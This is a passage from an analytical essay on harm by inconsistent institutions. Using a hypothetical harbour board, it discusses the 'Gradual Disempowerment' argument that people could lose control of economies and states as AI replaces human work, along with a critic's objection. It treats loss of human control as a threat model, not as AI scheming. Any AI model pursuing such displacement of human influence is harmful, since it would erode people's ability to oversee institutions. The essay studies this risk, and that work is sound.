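The board has the same project as before and about £153,000 less a year, so the residents have money-pumped it. This works only if the members vote sincerely and the rules allow motions that change the levy and the project together. The residents can't do this to a board that deals with one subject at a time, as many legislatures do, so such a board can keep raising the levy. Someone with worse intentions, such as a developer with a friend on the board, could use the same members' preferences to get the warehouses built.

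Inconsistency therefore gives some protection against harm that requires years of steady support, but little against harm that is quick and permanent, continues by default, or comes from something all the members want.

### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through a series of small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power. These institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

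The argument is that if AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and those that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by something like oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

The harbour board shows how this could happen without a change in anyone's goals. At first, all of the board's income comes from the town, so the members have to worry that a high levy will drive people away. Suppose an automated cargo terminal later provides 90% of the income. The board would then lose only 10% of its income if every resident left, so the members could ignore the town.

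Most of this argument doesn't require institutions to be coherent agents. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of influence could come from "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Even if thousands of firms and agencies want different things and each contradicts itself, people could still lose influence as long as all these institutions face pressure to replace them. That shared pressure works like the harbour board's agreement about money, but on a much larger scale and with competition removing those who disagree.

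In the most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe for governments, states become totalitarian and optimise for their own persistence and power. A state that did this deliberately would need a fairly stable aim. But the aim could be narrow, since officials who disagree about every policy may still agree that the state should survive and keep its budget.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, slowing or reversing some trends. He thinks accounts of this kind depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

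That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, and explain why they expect AI to weaken them. They also argue that fixing one problem can create another elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. But Jedlička is right that resistance might come early, while people still have most of their influence. The outcome depends on how quickly people react compared with how quickly they lose the means to do so, and neither argument establishes those speeds.

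Institutions could drift into this kind of harm without being consistent, though a legislature that keeps changing its mind might slow the replacement of people in government. Institutions would need to be fairly consistent to stop the harm. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take comprehensive regulation and international coordination, and a legislature that repeals each year's rules the next year can provide neither.

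### Telling the explanations apart

When an inconsistent body does steady harm, its critics need to know why, because the remedies differ. Replacing the chair does nothing about a levy that every member wants to raise. The explanations predict different results when something changes:

| Source of the harm | If a chair with different aims takes over | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree about resources | The budget keeps growing | Near-unanimous votes on income, close votes on how to spend it |
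| An agenda setter has a goal | The body changes direction | The same final policy from different starting points |
| Every likely policy harms the same outsiders | The policy may change, but the harm continues | Less harm once the outsiders have votes |
| Size outweighs disorder | The harm continues if the staff still lean the same way | Less harm after staff cuts, even if the body becomes better organised |

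An election often brings in a new chair and new members together, so a later change of direction doesn't show which of them caused it. Bodies that rotate the chair among the same members offer a better test of the chair's influence. Agreement about money is the easiest to check, because minutes usually record votes on both income and spending. It is harder to show that every likely policy falls in a harmful range, because that depends on plans that never came to a vote.

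Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring the fraction of an organisation's money or staff time that goes to activities unrelated to its mission. A researcher could use this measure to test whether size outweighs disorder. If Sohl-Dickstein is right that growth in capability can outweigh a loss of coherence, some growing organisations should spend a larger fraction on unrelated activities each year and still spend more on their mission in total.

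Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that when a government comes to rely less on its citizens' taxes and work, it should pay less attention to what they want, even if the same people are in charge and disagree as much as before. Oil discoveries offer a partial test, because they can change where a government's money comes from without changing who sits in its parliament. But the government still needs officials and soldiers, so oil discoveries can't show what would happen if it no longer needed people for those jobs either.
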